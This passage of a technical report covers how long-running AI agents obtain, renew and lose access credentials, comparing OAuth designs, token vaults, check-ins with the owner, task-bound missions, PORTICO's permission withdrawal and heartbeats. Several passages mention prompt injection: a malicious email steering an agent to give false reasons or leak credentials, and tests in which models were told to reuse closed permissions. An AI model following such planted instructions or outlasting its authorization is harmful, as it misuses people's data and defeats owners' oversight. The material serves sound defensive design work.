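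The identity provider also has limited control over when access ends. An agent can reuse an ID-JAG until it expires, and the access token from the last use can then run for its full lifetime. If the company cuts off the agent just after an ID-JAG is issued, access can last up to the lifetime of the ID-JAG plus that of the access token. With a five-minute ID-JAG and the 24-hour access token in the draft's examples, that is 24 hours and 5 minutes. With a one-hour access token, it is 65 minutes, but an 8-hour ID-JAG would raise that to 9 hours. The accounting service chooses the access token's lifetime, so a company that wants quick cut-offs has to get the service to agree to a short one.

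Central control reduces reliability. If the mail service's authorization server fails at 3 a.m., the invoice agent loses access only to mail, but an hour-long identity provider outage will cut off an agent with hourly tokens and short ID-JAGs from all three services.

The draft is also meant only for confidential clients. For public clients, such as most coding agents on laptops, Parecki and colleagues recommend the ordinary consent process. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) would address another gap by letting the identity provider issue a further ID-JAG when a task passes from one service to the next after the user has gone. It is one person's draft from August and has no formal standing.

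### A vault for refresh tokens

A company can also leave the services' refresh tokens unchanged but store them outside the agent. Auth0, a sign-in company, offers this in early access as *Token Vault Privileged Worker*, for agents whose users are absent. One of its examples is an agent "closing the books on a batch of invoices overnight".

The agent holds its own private key or certificate. To access the manager's mail, it sends Auth0 a signed request naming the agent, the user and the connection it needs. Auth0 checks the request and returns a short-lived access token. According to Auth0, the refresh token never leaves its systems. Keeping it there also removes one cause of the collisions between sub-agents, although the vault still has to coordinate its own refreshes.

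Auth0 lists several limits on a leaked agent credential. Each credential covers at most five connections and 20 scopes. Every request needs a one-time identifier, and Auth0 refuses the request if it can't check the identifier. A company can restrict the credential to known network addresses. The agent must also give a business purpose for each request, which is logged, though a thief could easily make one up.

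These are Auth0's own claims, and the announcement contains no tests or customer results. Auth0 says a thief would not get every user's data, but the numerical limits apply to connections and scopes, not to how many users the agent can name. A customer should find out what stops an agent with one mail connection from requesting access to a thousand mailboxes. The announcement also mentions no cutoff date for new tokens, so any cutoff has to come from the mail or accounting service, or from the customer.

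### Borrowed authority and the agent's own

So far the invoice agent has worked with the finance manager's authority. It could also have its own identity, just as a backup program has its own account. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, describes both arrangements.

When a user delegates authority through the usual consent process, the access token names the user as its subject. An agent with its own authority proves its identity directly to the authorization server and gets an access token in its own name. It can ask for another whenever it needs one, without a user session, consent screen or refresh token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent prove its identity with a short-lived credential that the company's systems issue and renew automatically.

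Giving an agent its own authority makes long runs much easier. The company could give the invoice agent an account in the accounting system, permission to read the contracts folder and access to a shared mailbox for suppliers. The job would then run for 72 hours or 14 days without depending on anyone's sign-in.

Giving the agent its own account also removes a useful limit. An agent that borrows the manager's authority can't post a correction that she isn't allowed to post, but one with its own account can do whatever an administrator has allowed, whoever is giving it instructions. A junior employee who can send it requests may be able to get a correction posted that they couldn't post themselves. To prevent this, the company has to make the agent or the accounting system check what the requester is allowed to do.

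The two arrangements also fail in opposite ways when the manager leaves the company. Suppose the company disables her account at 9:30 on Tuesday morning.

If the agent uses her authority through ID-JAGs and hourly tokens that it last renewed at 9:00, the identity provider refuses its next request and its access ends at 10:00. The company wants her personal access to end, but this also stops the company's own work. Some corrections are in the accounts and others aren't, and suppliers' replies arrive in a mailbox the agent can no longer read. Someone has to take over the job and authorize it again.

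Access may last much longer if the agent got its refresh tokens directly from the three services. Parecki and colleagues point out that the identity provider doesn't see these direct connections between applications. Disabling the manager's account in the central system won't stop the mail service from renewing the agent's token unless the mail service is notified that she has left. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to security notices, such as notice of a disabled user account, and discard the affected tokens when one arrives.

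If an agent has its own identity, services keep accepting its tokens after the employee responsible for it leaves. Its work continues, but the company may have lost the only person who knew what the agent was for. Warnings about failures or an approaching renewal limit may go to a closed mailbox. A notice about the employee's account doesn't help either, because the agent's tokens name only the agent. The company needs a record of who is responsible for each agent and a rule for what happens when that person leaves, such as a week to name a successor before renewal stops. The renewal limit then ends access for any agents this process misses.

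*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a combined approach, in which access tokens identify the user as the subject and the agent as the party acting for them. The accounting system's log would then distinguish the manager's own corrections from the agent's, and her departure could still end the access. The ID-JAG draft has an optional field for the acting party but leaves the rules for it to later work.

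### Whether the long-lived secret has only moved

An agent that gets a new credential every hour for three days still depends on some key or permission that lasts all three days, and a thief could steal that instead. The table lists what the thief would look for in each design.

| Design | What lasts | Where it is | What a copy allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent renewal | Refresh token | With the agent | New tokens until expiry or revocation, if the thief can also pass any check on the client |
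| Hadoop | The renewer's Kerberos identity | Job scheduler | Extending tokens that name this renewer, up to seven days |
| AgentBound | Standing delegation and signing keys | Delegation system | The delegation alone can't act; stolen keys could undermine the whole system |
| ID-JAG | Identity provider's refresh token | With the agent | New ID-JAGs for whatever company policy allows, if the thief can also pass the client checks |
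| Auth0's vault | Agent's private key or certificate | With the agent | New access tokens within the credential's limits |

The objection is partly right. Under ID-JAG, one refresh token at the identity provider can replace three at separate services, so a thief who can use it may gain more from one theft. AgentBound doesn't resolve this, because Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody steals the signing keys.

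Keeping the renewal credential in a separate service can be much safer than keeping it with the agent. An agent reads emails from strangers and runs tools that may have flaws, while a renewal service can be a small program that does neither. Kasselman and colleagues say that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because a malicious message could cause it to reveal them. They also suggest, but don't require, that companies keep the agent's private key in hardware that can sign requests without releasing the key.

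Such hardware stops an intruder from renewing tokens after losing access to the agent's machine. Suppose an intruder controls the machine from 1 to 3 a.m. If the refresh token and the program's secret are in files, the intruder can copy both and keep renewing from elsewhere after 3 a.m. If the key is in hardware, the intruder can request tokens only until 3 a.m., and the last one-hour token expires by 4 a.m. A private key in an ordinary file can also be copied, although Auth0's restriction on network addresses would make the copy harder to use from elsewhere.

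A renewal service can also refuse to renew a credential based on information that a refresh token alone wouldn't provide. Kasselman and colleagues describe checking at each renewal whether the agent's software has changed and whether it is running where it should. These checks may catch a tampered program, but they won't detect that an unmodified agent is following instructions from a malicious email.

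The remaining problem is that a vault keeps many users' refresh tokens in one place. Auth0 warns companies against building their own database of refresh tokens because one leak could expose every user, and the same reasoning applies to Auth0's vault. A specialist may well protect the tokens better than most customers could, but a successful attack would affect far more people. The mail and accounting services have to enforce the end date themselves, because a thief with the refresh tokens and the applications' secrets could go straight to those services and bypass a limit set only in the vault.

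## Asking the person again while the work is under way

A renewal service can check that the agent's program hasn't changed and that the finance manager still works for the company, but it can't determine whether she still wants the invoices reconciled. Suppose the company's auditors tell her on Tuesday afternoon that they will redo the quarter's accounts themselves. All the agent's credentials remain valid, and no computer system has a record of the auditors' decision. A regular signal from the agent's machine could show that the agent is running, but the service would have to ask the manager whether she still wants the work done.

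### The case for letting access lapse

The manager could cancel the agent's access herself, but she would have to remember that the agent is running, and she may have to visit a settings page at each of the three services. If access ends unless she renews it, the agent stops even if she forgets about it. A ceiling also ends access without any action from her, but only once, at a set time. With the Friday ceiling described earlier, the agent could keep posting unwanted corrections until it finished the job, or until Friday at the latest. A daily check-in would stop it within a day unless she renewed its access.

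In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority. They argue that a person should be able to delegate a bounded task and intervene while it is running. Asking that person whether the agent may continue gives them a regular chance to intervene.

Regular sign-in also limits how long a stolen credential works. Google Cloud warns that an intruder who copies a refresh token can keep renewing access without a password or second factor, because the user has already signed in. Companies can set a session length, after which the refresh token stops working and the user must sign in again. Google moved existing customers from "Never Expire" to 16 hours so that they wouldn't "mistakenly grant infinite session length" (*Improving your security with shorter Session Length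 defaults*, 2023).

### Proving identity and approving the work

*Re-authentication* means signing in again, which shows that the right person is present. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of checking that a user hasn't walked away without logging out. NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token may remain valid long after the user has left.

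*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) uses a field called `auth_time` to record when the user last signed in, and renewing a token doesn't change it. At 3 a.m. on Wednesday, the invoice agent could hold an access token issued seconds earlier whose `auth_time` is still 9 a.m. on Monday, 42 hours before.

*Re-consent* is the user approving the agent's access again. It shows that whoever is signed in agreed to the access on the screen, but if the last sign-in was long ago, that could be anyone who sits down at the manager's unlocked laptop. Re-authentication shows who signed in, but not that they agreed to the agent's access. The manager may sign in on Tuesday morning because a tool asked her to, without seeing any mention of invoices.

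Some re-authentication involves no person. Google notes that when a company uses an outside identity provider and the user's session with that provider is still valid, an expired cloud session can restart without the user entering anything. The company may believe that its staff confirm their presence every 16 hours when their browsers are renewing the sessions automatically.

### Four ways to reach the owner

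Bertocci and Campbell's protocol lets a service demand a stronger or more recent sign-in for a particular request, which they call *step-up authentication*. The service returns an `insufficient_user_authentication` error with the required sign-in method, the maximum sign-in age, or both. The agent's software then sends the user's browser to the authorization server. An accounting service could accept routine corrections using Monday's sign-in but require a new one before a correction above $10,000. The protocol doesn't help when the user is away, because somebody has to be at the browser.

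The device flow lets a user sign in on a different device from the one that needs access. *OAuth 2.0 Device Authorization Grant* (Denniss, Bradley and colleagues, 2019) defines it for devices such as televisions and printers that have no convenient browser or keyboard. The device displays a web address and a short code, the user opens the address on a phone, enters the code and approves, and the device asks the authorization server every few seconds whether the user has finished. An agent could send the address and code to its owner in a message. However, Denniss and colleagues advise software to start this process only when the user prompts it, and specifically not when a session expires, so an agent that starts it by itself overnight would be going against that advice.

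Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) suits absent owners better, because the software can start the process and the authorization server contacts the user. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank teller who needs to check the identity of a customer in the branch, and the customer confirms it on a separate device, often a smartphone. The server authenticates the user and then must obtain a separate decision on the request, so one exchange covers both re-authentication and consent. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* offers CIBA for AI agents that work in the background and need approval for sensitive actions.

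To prevent unwanted prompts, a CIBA authorization server can require a secret code known only to the user before it sends anything to their phone. The software must ask for the code each time and may not store it, so an agent can't supply it while its owner is asleep. Fernandez and colleagues suggest waiving the code for software that already has an established connection with the user.

*AAuth* (White, 2025), a May draft that expired that November, proposed a grant designed for agents. The agent sends the authorization server the permissions it wants and a reason in plain language. The server shows the user that reason word for word, along with a description of each permission, which the server fetches from the service concerned. If a malicious email has taken control of the invoice agent, the agent may give a false reason, but the manager would still see from the accounting service's own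 description that she is allowing changes to the accounts.

In White's examples, a request stays open for 600 seconds and the resulting token lasts 900 seconds. If the manager had to approve every 15-minute token, she would give 288 approvals per service in 72 hours. It therefore makes sense to use the grant for occasional sensitive actions and another method of renewal for the rest of the work.

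### From the refused correction to the resumed task

Step-up and CIBA can work together if the authorization server supports both, and Fernandez and colleagues mention step-up as a use of CIBA. For example, the invoice agent might reach a large correction at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, while the manager is in a meeting.

1. The agent's software sends the correction to the accounting service with its current access token.
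2. The service refuses with a 401 and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. The reply includes `acr_values`, a list of acceptable sign-in methods.
3. The software saves the correction and the agent's progress, and marks that item as waiting. It then sends the authorization server a CIBA request with the permission it needs, the same `acr_values`, a `login_hint` such as the manager's email address, and a short `binding_message` that identifies the transaction. It proves its own identity in the same request.
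4. The authorization server immediately returns an identifier for the request (`auth_req_id`), the number of seconds before it expires and the shortest interval between checks. In Fernandez and colleagues' example these are 120 seconds and 2 seconds.
5. The server contacts the manager's phone. She proves her identity and then approves or refuses the request.
6. In the meantime the software asks for the result at the permitted interval. Until she decides, the server replies `authorization_pending`.
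7. After she approves, the server returns a new access token. The `auth_req_id` stops working.
8. The software loads the saved correction and sends it again with the new token. The accounting service checks the sign-in recorded there and posts the correction.

Before step 8 the agent should read the invoice again, since a supplier may have sent a credit note during the wait.

Step 6 describes CIBA's *poll* mode, which requires a running program. In *ping* mode the authorization server notifies the software when the result is ready, and the software collects it. In *push* mode the server sends the tokens directly. These two modes suit an agent whose machine shuts down when idle, because the incoming message can start it again. But they need a web address that can receive messages, which a coding agent on a laptop usually lacks.

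The manager may see very little on her phone. The binding message is meant to match the prompt to the transaction, and providers keep it short. Auth0 allows 64 characters, and Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* allow 8, which is enough for an invoice number but not for an explanation of a correction. Auth0 also accepts a structured list of the permissions requested, which can hold more detail.

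### How long a request waits

Most of these requests are designed for a person who will answer within minutes. The table shows what happens to a request sent at 2 a.m. on Tuesday.

| Request | Stays open for | Lapses at |
|---|---|---|
| CIBA, in the standard's example | 120 seconds | 2:02 a.m. |
| Auth0, ordinary CIBA request | At most 300 seconds | 2:05 a.m. |
| White's draft, in its example | 600 seconds | 2:10 a.m. |
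| Device flow, in the standard's example | 1,800 seconds | 2:30 a.m. |
| Auth0, CIBA request by email | At most 72 hours | 2 a.m. on Friday |

Only the email request would still be open when the manager arrives at nine. To cover the seven hours with five-minute requests, the agent would have to send 84, and each might make her phone buzz.

CIBA's designers discussed this problem in the thread *clients may want to influence lifetime of auth_req_id*. One participant argued that a shopper at a till needs only a few minutes to approve a payment, but that a user should have 24 hours or more to approve a scheduled transfer to savings. Another objected that letting the software decide how long the server must keep a request open could cause security and scaling problems. As a compromise, the final standard lets the software request a lifetime, which the server may take into account.

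*CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026), a newer proposal, describes how an authorization server could use CIBA to wake a device the user has already registered. This may make it easier to get a prompt to the right phone, but the owner still has to be awake to answer it.

If the invoice agent stops all work when it sends the 2 a.m. request, it sits idle for seven hours, or about 10% of its 72 hours. Much of its work is waiting for suppliers, who don't reply overnight either, so the delay may be smaller. An agent with a long queue of code to write would lose the whole seven hours.

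### NIST's intervals

Companies that want regular check-ins can start from the three intervals in NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*. The interval depends on how much confidence the service needs in the user's identity. NIST published the current edition of its guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, in July 2025 to replace the 2024 draft of *Digital Identity Guidelines*.

| Level | Sign in again after | Sign in again if inactive for |
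|---|---|---|
| AAL1, basic confidence | 30 days (recommended) | No limit required |
| AAL2, high confidence | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| AAL3, very high confidence | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

At every level, the service must set a definite overall time limit, even where NIST only recommends its length. The rules for AAL2 used to be stricter. OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, a copy of an earlier edition, requires users to sign in again every 12 hours and after 30 minutes of inactivity.

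These intervals apply to a person's session with a service. NIST recognizes that access and refresh tokens may remain valid long after that session ends, so its limits don't by themselves require anyone to reapprove an agent every 12 or 24 hours. A company can still use the overall limits as check-in intervals for its agents, but the inactivity limits are a poor fit because the owner of an overnight agent is expected to be inactive.

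### When a session limit stopped unattended software

Google Cloud's session control can apply such a limit to software that nobody is watching. Administrators choose a period from 1 to 24 hours, which runs out whether or not the user has been active. The limit covers outside applications that use Google Cloud permissions as well as Google's own tools.

*Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that an outside application gets no sign that the session has expired until it next tries to refresh its access token. The server then returns the general error `invalid_grant`, and only the secondary code `invalid_rapt` identifies the session limit as the cause. Before the session control existed, refresh tokens rarely expired during use, so many applications handled the error badly or ignored it.

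Fivetran sells connectors that copy data between services without a person present. Its support page *Error* documents a Google Play connector that failed about every 24 hours because the customer's session limit had expired. Okta attributes similar failures in an automated Gmail connector to Google's re-authentication setting. Kugelmann's *GCP Session Length* (2019) describes a command-line administration tool that worked for an hour after he signed in again and then failed. These reports establish the cause but not how many customers it affected.

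The fixes people proposed all made the check-in less frequent or removed it. Fivetran tells customers to lengthen the session. Google's maximum is 24 hours, so a customer already at that setting has to exempt the connector or switch the control off. Someone replying to Kugelmann asked whether he could set the length to unlimited. Google lets administrators exempt trusted applications, including those that run on a user's credentials when the user isn't there to sign in. Its session control doesn't apply to service accounts, which belong to programs, so a company can avoid the interruptions by moving the work to one.

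An exemption may be reasonable for a connector that copies the same data every night. It would be a bad choice for the invoice agent, because the manager would lose the only regular chance to stop it.

If the manager signed in again each morning, a 16-hour limit, Google's default, would leave the invoice agent without access for a third of its 72-hour run. Her 9 a.m. sign-in would expire at 1 a.m., and the agent would have no access until she signed in again at nine.

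### A check-in every 12 hours

Suppose the company chooses a check-in every 12 hours, NIST's limit for AAL3. A run of *T* hours with a check-in every *I* hours needs *T*/*I* − 1 check-ins when *I* divides *T* evenly, because none is needed when the job ends. The invoice agent therefore needs 72/12 − 1 = 5 check-ins, at 9 p.m. on Monday, 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on Tuesday, and 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on Wednesday.

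Three of the five check-ins come while the manager is at home. If she answers work messages only at the office, the agent stops at 9 p.m. and waits until 9 a.m. the next day. It works 12 hours a day and finishes half the job by Thursday morning. If the task needs 72 hours of access, it isn't finished until 9 p.m. the following Monday, because the agent waits all weekend for an answer to Friday evening's check-in.

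A 24-hour interval leaves only two check-ins, at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the manager is at her desk. The time of day matters as much as the interval here. If the job had started at 6 p.m., the first check-in would come an hour after she had gone home, and the agent would wait 15 hours for her answer. Her approval would then move the later check-ins to 9 a.m.

### Asking early

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask before the manager leaves. NIST allows services to warn users that a session is about to end and let them sign in again before it does, which resets the time limit. An agent can do the same at 5 p.m., with a message that reports the day's work and asks whether to continue overnight. This also follows the advice in the device flow specification, since the manager is there to start the process.

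An approval given at the end of the workday has to last until someone can renew it. From 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. is 16 hours, exactly Google's default session length. A 12-hour approval given at 5 p.m. expires at 5 a.m. and leaves the agent idle for four hours. From 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 64 hours, more than twice the longest session Google's control allows, so the company must either accept a longer approval for weekends or let the agent stop.

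Asking early works for scheduled check-ins, because everyone knows when they are due. It doesn't help when the agent discovers at 2 a.m. that it needs to make a large correction. An early answer is also based on less information, since the manager can't consider at five what she learns at six.

### Asking in batches

The agent can also collect its questions. If eight large corrections come up overnight, it can hold them and send one request at nine. The manager is interrupted once instead of eight times, and she can compare the corrections. Three errors from the same supplier may have one cause, which would be hard to spot in separate prompts.

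A batch suits corrections that don't depend on each other. If the agent needs an answer on the first before it can work out the second, holding the first until morning delays both. The request also has to show all eight items, which won't fit in a 64-character message, so the agent should send the details separately or use a structured list of permissions. The manager should be able to refuse one item and approve the rest, though she may not read all eight.

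### Continuing with reduced access

The agent can keep working with reduced access while it waits. Bertocci and Campbell point out that an application may do better to keep its older tokens alongside a new one and choose the right token for each call. The accounting service's refusal at 2 a.m. applies to one large correction, so the agent can still use its existing token to match other invoices and post small corrections. The seven-hour wait delays one item instead of the whole job.

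Limiting an agent's access is harder when a scheduled check-in lapses, because the whole permission is then in doubt. The agent's software could ask for a narrower scope at its next refresh, such as permission to read the accounts but not change them. But the refresh token would still carry the full permission, and a thief or a faulty program could request all of it. The narrower scope is a real limit only if the authorization server imposes it.

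Read-only access also carries a risk, because the agent would keep going through the manager's mail and the company's contracts even if she no longer wanted the job done. Reduced access therefore needs its own end time. For the invoice agent, noon on the next working day would be reasonable, since that gives the manager three hours at her desk to answer. If she doesn't, the agent loses its remaining access and leaves a list of what it had posted and what was still waiting.

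## Renewal that depends on the task still being live

If the invoice agent finishes early, at 4 p.m. on Wednesday, its refresh tokens keep working until the Friday 5 p.m. ceiling described earlier. Anyone who steals them during those 49 hours can use permissions granted for a job that is already done. Several proposals from 2026 would end access when the task ends instead of on a fixed date.

### A record of the task at the authorization server

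An ordinary authorization server records the finance manager's consent but not the task it was for. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a *mission*, an approved task that the authorization server stores and that every later token depends on. The draft, dated July 6, is one person's proposal and has no formal standing at the IETF. It expires on January 7, 2027 unless McGuinness renews it.

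McGuinness argues that Rich Authorization Requests, OAuth's existing way to describe permissions in detail, don't solve this problem. Two tokens issued ten minutes apart for the same task would share no reference, and there is no record of the task that anyone could suspend or complete.

One of McGuinness's examples is an agent that reconciles a quarter's invoices. Suppose a finance manager uses this agent at a company that keeps mail, accounting and contracts behind a single authorization server.

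1. The agent's software submits an *intent*, a structured description of the task. It must give a goal in plain words, the services the task needs and an expiry date, here 5 p.m. on Friday. It may also list limits, success criteria and the exact permissions it proposes. The software sends all this directly to the authorization server, so nobody can alter it in the browser.
2. The server works out which permissions the task needs. For accounting, it might allow the agent to read invoices issued between July 1 and September 30 and to post entries of up to $500.
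3. The manager signs in, and the server shows her those permissions, with the goal and expiry date as context. A screen that shows only the goal doesn't comply, because the goal grants nothing.
4. When she approves, the server stores the mission and marks it `active`. It also stores two cryptographic fingerprints, one of the task description and one of the permissions, so that an auditor can detect later changes. Only the mission's state can change after this.
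5. The server issues access tokens. Each one lists the permissions it carries and has a `mission` claim, a signed field that contains the mission's identifier, the address of the server that approved it and the fingerprint of the approved permissions.
6. Each time the software refreshes a token or exchanges one token for another, the server checks that the mission is still `active`. If it isn't, the server refuses with `invalid_grant`. No token may expire later than the mission itself.

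The accounting service can check the permissions in the token without contacting the authorization server. It can also refuse tokens that have no `mission` claim, so that the agent can't get around the mission by presenting an ordinary token with the same permissions.

### How a mission ends

A mission in McGuinness's draft is `active`, `revoked` or `expired`, and the last two states are permanent. The server must let the user, the approver or an administrator revoke a mission by its identifier, even if they don't hold a token.

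This helps when the auditors decide on Tuesday afternoon to redo the accounts themselves. The manager revokes one mission instead of visiting three settings pages. The agent may still run for one token lifetime, which is five minutes in McGuinness's examples. In an earlier architecture note, McGuinness says the design doesn't promise perfect real-time termination.

But the manager still has to revoke the mission, and the same is true when the agent finishes on Wednesday afternoon. An intent may include success criteria for the approver and the auditor to read, such as "All Q3 invoices reconciled", but McGuinness forbids the server to use them to grant or withhold authority. The mission stays `active` until someone revokes it or until Friday at 5 p.m., so by default the 49-hour gap remains.

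The earlier note had five states, including `suspended` and `completed`, and one of its main arguments was that authority could end because the business purpose had ended. The July draft leaves those states to an optional companion specification. Without the companion, the agent's software can get most of the same effect by revoking its own refresh token when it finishes, which OAuth already allows. A server may treat that as revoking the whole mission, provided its operator documents the behavior.

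### Limits on a mission

An approved mission's permissions and duration can't be extended without another approval. If the agent finds that a second-quarter invoice explains a mismatch, the server won't extend its permissions to cover that invoice until someone approves again. If the agent needs more time because a supplier hasn't replied by Friday afternoon, the manager has to approve a new mission or a successor to the old one.

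The intent can also cap how many times the server issues tokens for the mission. McGuinness's invoice example sets the cap at 200. The finance manager's agent needs 216, three at the start and 213 renewals, if it follows McGuinness's recommendation to get a separate token for each service. Under the 200 cap, it would lose one service at 3 a.m. on Thursday and the other two at 4 a.m., with five hours of work left. Five-minute tokens would reach the cap in under 17 hours of continuous work with a single service, so an owner has to work out the number of renewals before setting a cap.

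Sub-agents get their own tokens under the same mission. The main agent's access token is exchanged for one with the same or fewer permissions, tied to the sub-agent's own cryptographic key. In McGuinness's example, a sub-agent may read invoices but can't post entries, because the approved permissions don't let the main agent pass on that permission. Revoking the mission stops new tokens for every sub-agent at once. Sub-agents also avoid the 2 a.m. collision described earlier, because they don't share a refresh token.

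Each of the finance manager's three services has its own authorization server, but the July draft covers only a single server. Another companion specification would let an authorization server at a different company honor the mission, but the original server can't count the tokens the other server issues. The manager would get her single off switch only if all three providers adopted both documents. In *Mission-Bound OAuth*, McGuinness ends a four-part series on the design by questioning whether missions belong in OAuth.

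### Missions in Hardt's AAuth

Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a separate protocol that gives missions a larger role. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) is an individual draft from August, unrelated to White's draft of the same name, described earlier. Each agent signs every request with its own key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. A *person server* acts for the user. It approves missions, can contact the user, and handles the agent's requests for access.

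Missions are optional in AAuth. The agent proposes one in ordinary prose, as in Hardt's example of a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000. The user can question the agent and change the text before approving it. The person server then stores the approved version, which nobody can edit, and keeps a log that includes each token request with the agent's reason, each question put to the user, and any actions the agent reports.

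AAuth has no refresh tokens. For the invoice agent, an hourly renewal at the accounting service would work like this:

1. The agent asks the accounting service for access again and names the mission. The service can narrow the scope, demand more or refuse.
2. If it agrees, it returns a signed *resource token*, which states what it is willing to allow.
3. The agent sends the resource token to the person server.
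4. The person server compares the request with the mission and the log. If the request fits, the agent gets a new access token, either from the person server or from the accounting service's own authorization server.

Both the service and the person server therefore make a new decision every hour. Under McGuinness's design, the authorization server checks whether the mission is `active`. Hardt's person server can also check whether the request makes sense for the task at that point. If the invoice agent requested access to the payroll system, the person server could refuse because nothing in the mission calls for it.

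The person server could also refuse a reasonable request. An agent that works overnight depends on the person server to decide without waking the manager, and Hardt allows a person or an AI system to make the decision. The protection the mission gives depends on the quality of those decisions, and Hardt leaves the method to each person server.

A mission normally ends when the agent sends the person server a summary of what it has done and the user accepts it. If the user asks a follow-up question instead, the mission continues. After a mission ends, the agent must stop acting on it, and the person server must reject any request made under it.

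| | McGuinness's mission | Hardt's mission |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Specific permissions, with the goal as context | A description in prose, with an optional list of tools |
| Renewal | Refresh token, if the mission is `active` | New request to the service and the person server |
| States | `active`, `revoked`, `expired` | `active`, `terminated` |
| End date | Required | None in the approved record |
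| Completion | Left to a companion specification | The agent proposes it and the user accepts |

The end date matters if the manager doesn't answer. Suppose the invoice agent sends its summary on Wednesday, after the manager has left for a week's holiday. McGuinness's mission would expire on Friday, but Hardt's would stay `active` until she accepted the summary, unless the person server had its own rule for ending it. An earlier draft, *AAuth-Mission* (Hardt, 2026), covered lifecycle management and an administrative interface for missions, but the August draft leaves revocation and administration to a later specification.

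### Ending a permission when a subgoal closes

An agent may need a permission for only a few minutes of a long task. The invoice agent needs a supplier's contract only while it settles a dispute with that supplier, but a mission would normally let it read the contract for all 72 hours. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes this problem for coding agents and presents PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions when the reason for them ends.

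Before the agent starts, someone writes a contract for the task. It lists the files the agent can use from the beginning, the files it may ask to use temporarily, the events that end that temporary access, and what the agent may never do. Santos-Grueiro's running example is a change that passes a timeout setting from one file, `src/api.py`, to another, `src/serialization.py`.

1. At the start the agent can use `src/api.py` and its test file, and can run that test.
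2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses because the contract doesn't allow them.
3. It asks for access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract lists this file as available on request, so PORTICO gives the agent *handles*, temporary references that work only for particular files and actions under this grant.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. PORTICO runs the tests and they pass. It removes the handles from the agent's list of tools.
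6. The agent tries to use an old handle. PORTICO refuses.

After a grant closes, the agent still remembers the file's name and what it read there. To use the file again, it needs a new grant, and its own request isn't enough to get one. Something outside the model has to justify the grant, such as a person's approval or a new phase of the work.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task and stayed within its scope in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused every time, while the other version always allowed it.

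That result is nearly guaranteed by the test's design, since withdrawal is the only thing the comparator lacks. It shows that the mechanism works and didn't stop the agent from finishing those ten tasks. A follow-up tested more serious actions, including changing files, altering Git data and sending data over the network. In six cases, a model used a temporary permission properly, then received a malicious instruction to use it again after it had closed. PORTICO blocked all six, and the comparator allowed them. Santos-Grueiro presents these as targeted tests, so they don't show how often agents would misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

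PORTICO was tested on 14 tasks from eight public Python projects, including Flask and Requests, under six conditions. The agent completed every task without a forbidden action in all six, including the one that gave it full access, so PORTICO had nothing to prevent.

In a supplementary set of 42 runs, agents completed 31 tasks under PORTICO, compared with all 42 when permissions stayed open. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed permissions too early or offered no way to reopen them, and to models that didn't ask for a new grant. An owner who found the invoice agent stuck like this might well turn off the closures, just as Google Cloud customers lengthened or removed session limits that broke their connectors.

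A contract could give the invoice agent access to a supplier's folder when an invoice doesn't match, and end that access when the accounting service records the dispute as settled. If there were twelve disputes and each needed the folder for ten minutes, the agent would have folder access for two hours in total instead of 72. The system has to check that access is still open whenever the agent uses the permission, because an hourly token would outlast most of these ten-minute periods. Actions that start before access closes but arrive afterward need separate treatment, which the next part covers.

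### Leases and heartbeats

PORTICO runs beside the agent and can detect when a test passes, but a distant authorization server may receive nothing from the agent between renewals. If the company shuts down the program that controls the agent, the server may keep renewing the agent's tokens unless someone revokes them. A *heartbeat* is a regular signal that the controlling program sends, and the server stops renewing the tokens if the signal stops.

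The idea goes back to the *lease*, which Gray and Cheriton proposed in 1989 for networks where each computer keeps its own copies of shared files. The file server gives a computer a short lease on a file, during which no one else can change the file without that computer's approval. A computer that still needs the file renews the lease before it expires. If the computer crashes and can't respond, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change, without having to find out what happened. Santos-Grueiro names leases among the precedents for PORTICO.

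Google's six-month idle limit works like a very slow heartbeat, while a real heartbeat mechanism can cut off an agent within minutes. Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026) ties credentials to heartbeats to revoke access for swarms of AI agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), which deals with agents that replace and copy themselves, cites Deochake's paper.

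When the controller fails, a heartbeat ends access only after a delay. Suppose the controller sends a signal every *h* minutes, the server stops renewing access tokens after *k* consecutive missed signals, and each token lasts *a* minutes.

1. At time 0 the controller sends a signal and fails immediately afterwards.
2. The server expects signals at *h*, 2*h* and so on. It stops renewing at *kh*, when the *k*th signal is missing.
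3. Just before *kh*, the agent renews its token. The new token works until just before *kh* + *a*.

The agent's access can therefore outlast its controller by up to *kh* + *a*, plus a little for network delays. If the controller fails at a random moment and the agent renews each token as it expires, access outlasts the controller by an average of (*k* − ½)*h* + *a*/2.

| Signal every | Missed signals before cut-off | Token lifetime | Longest delay | Average delay |
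|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | 60 minutes | 63 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 3 | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
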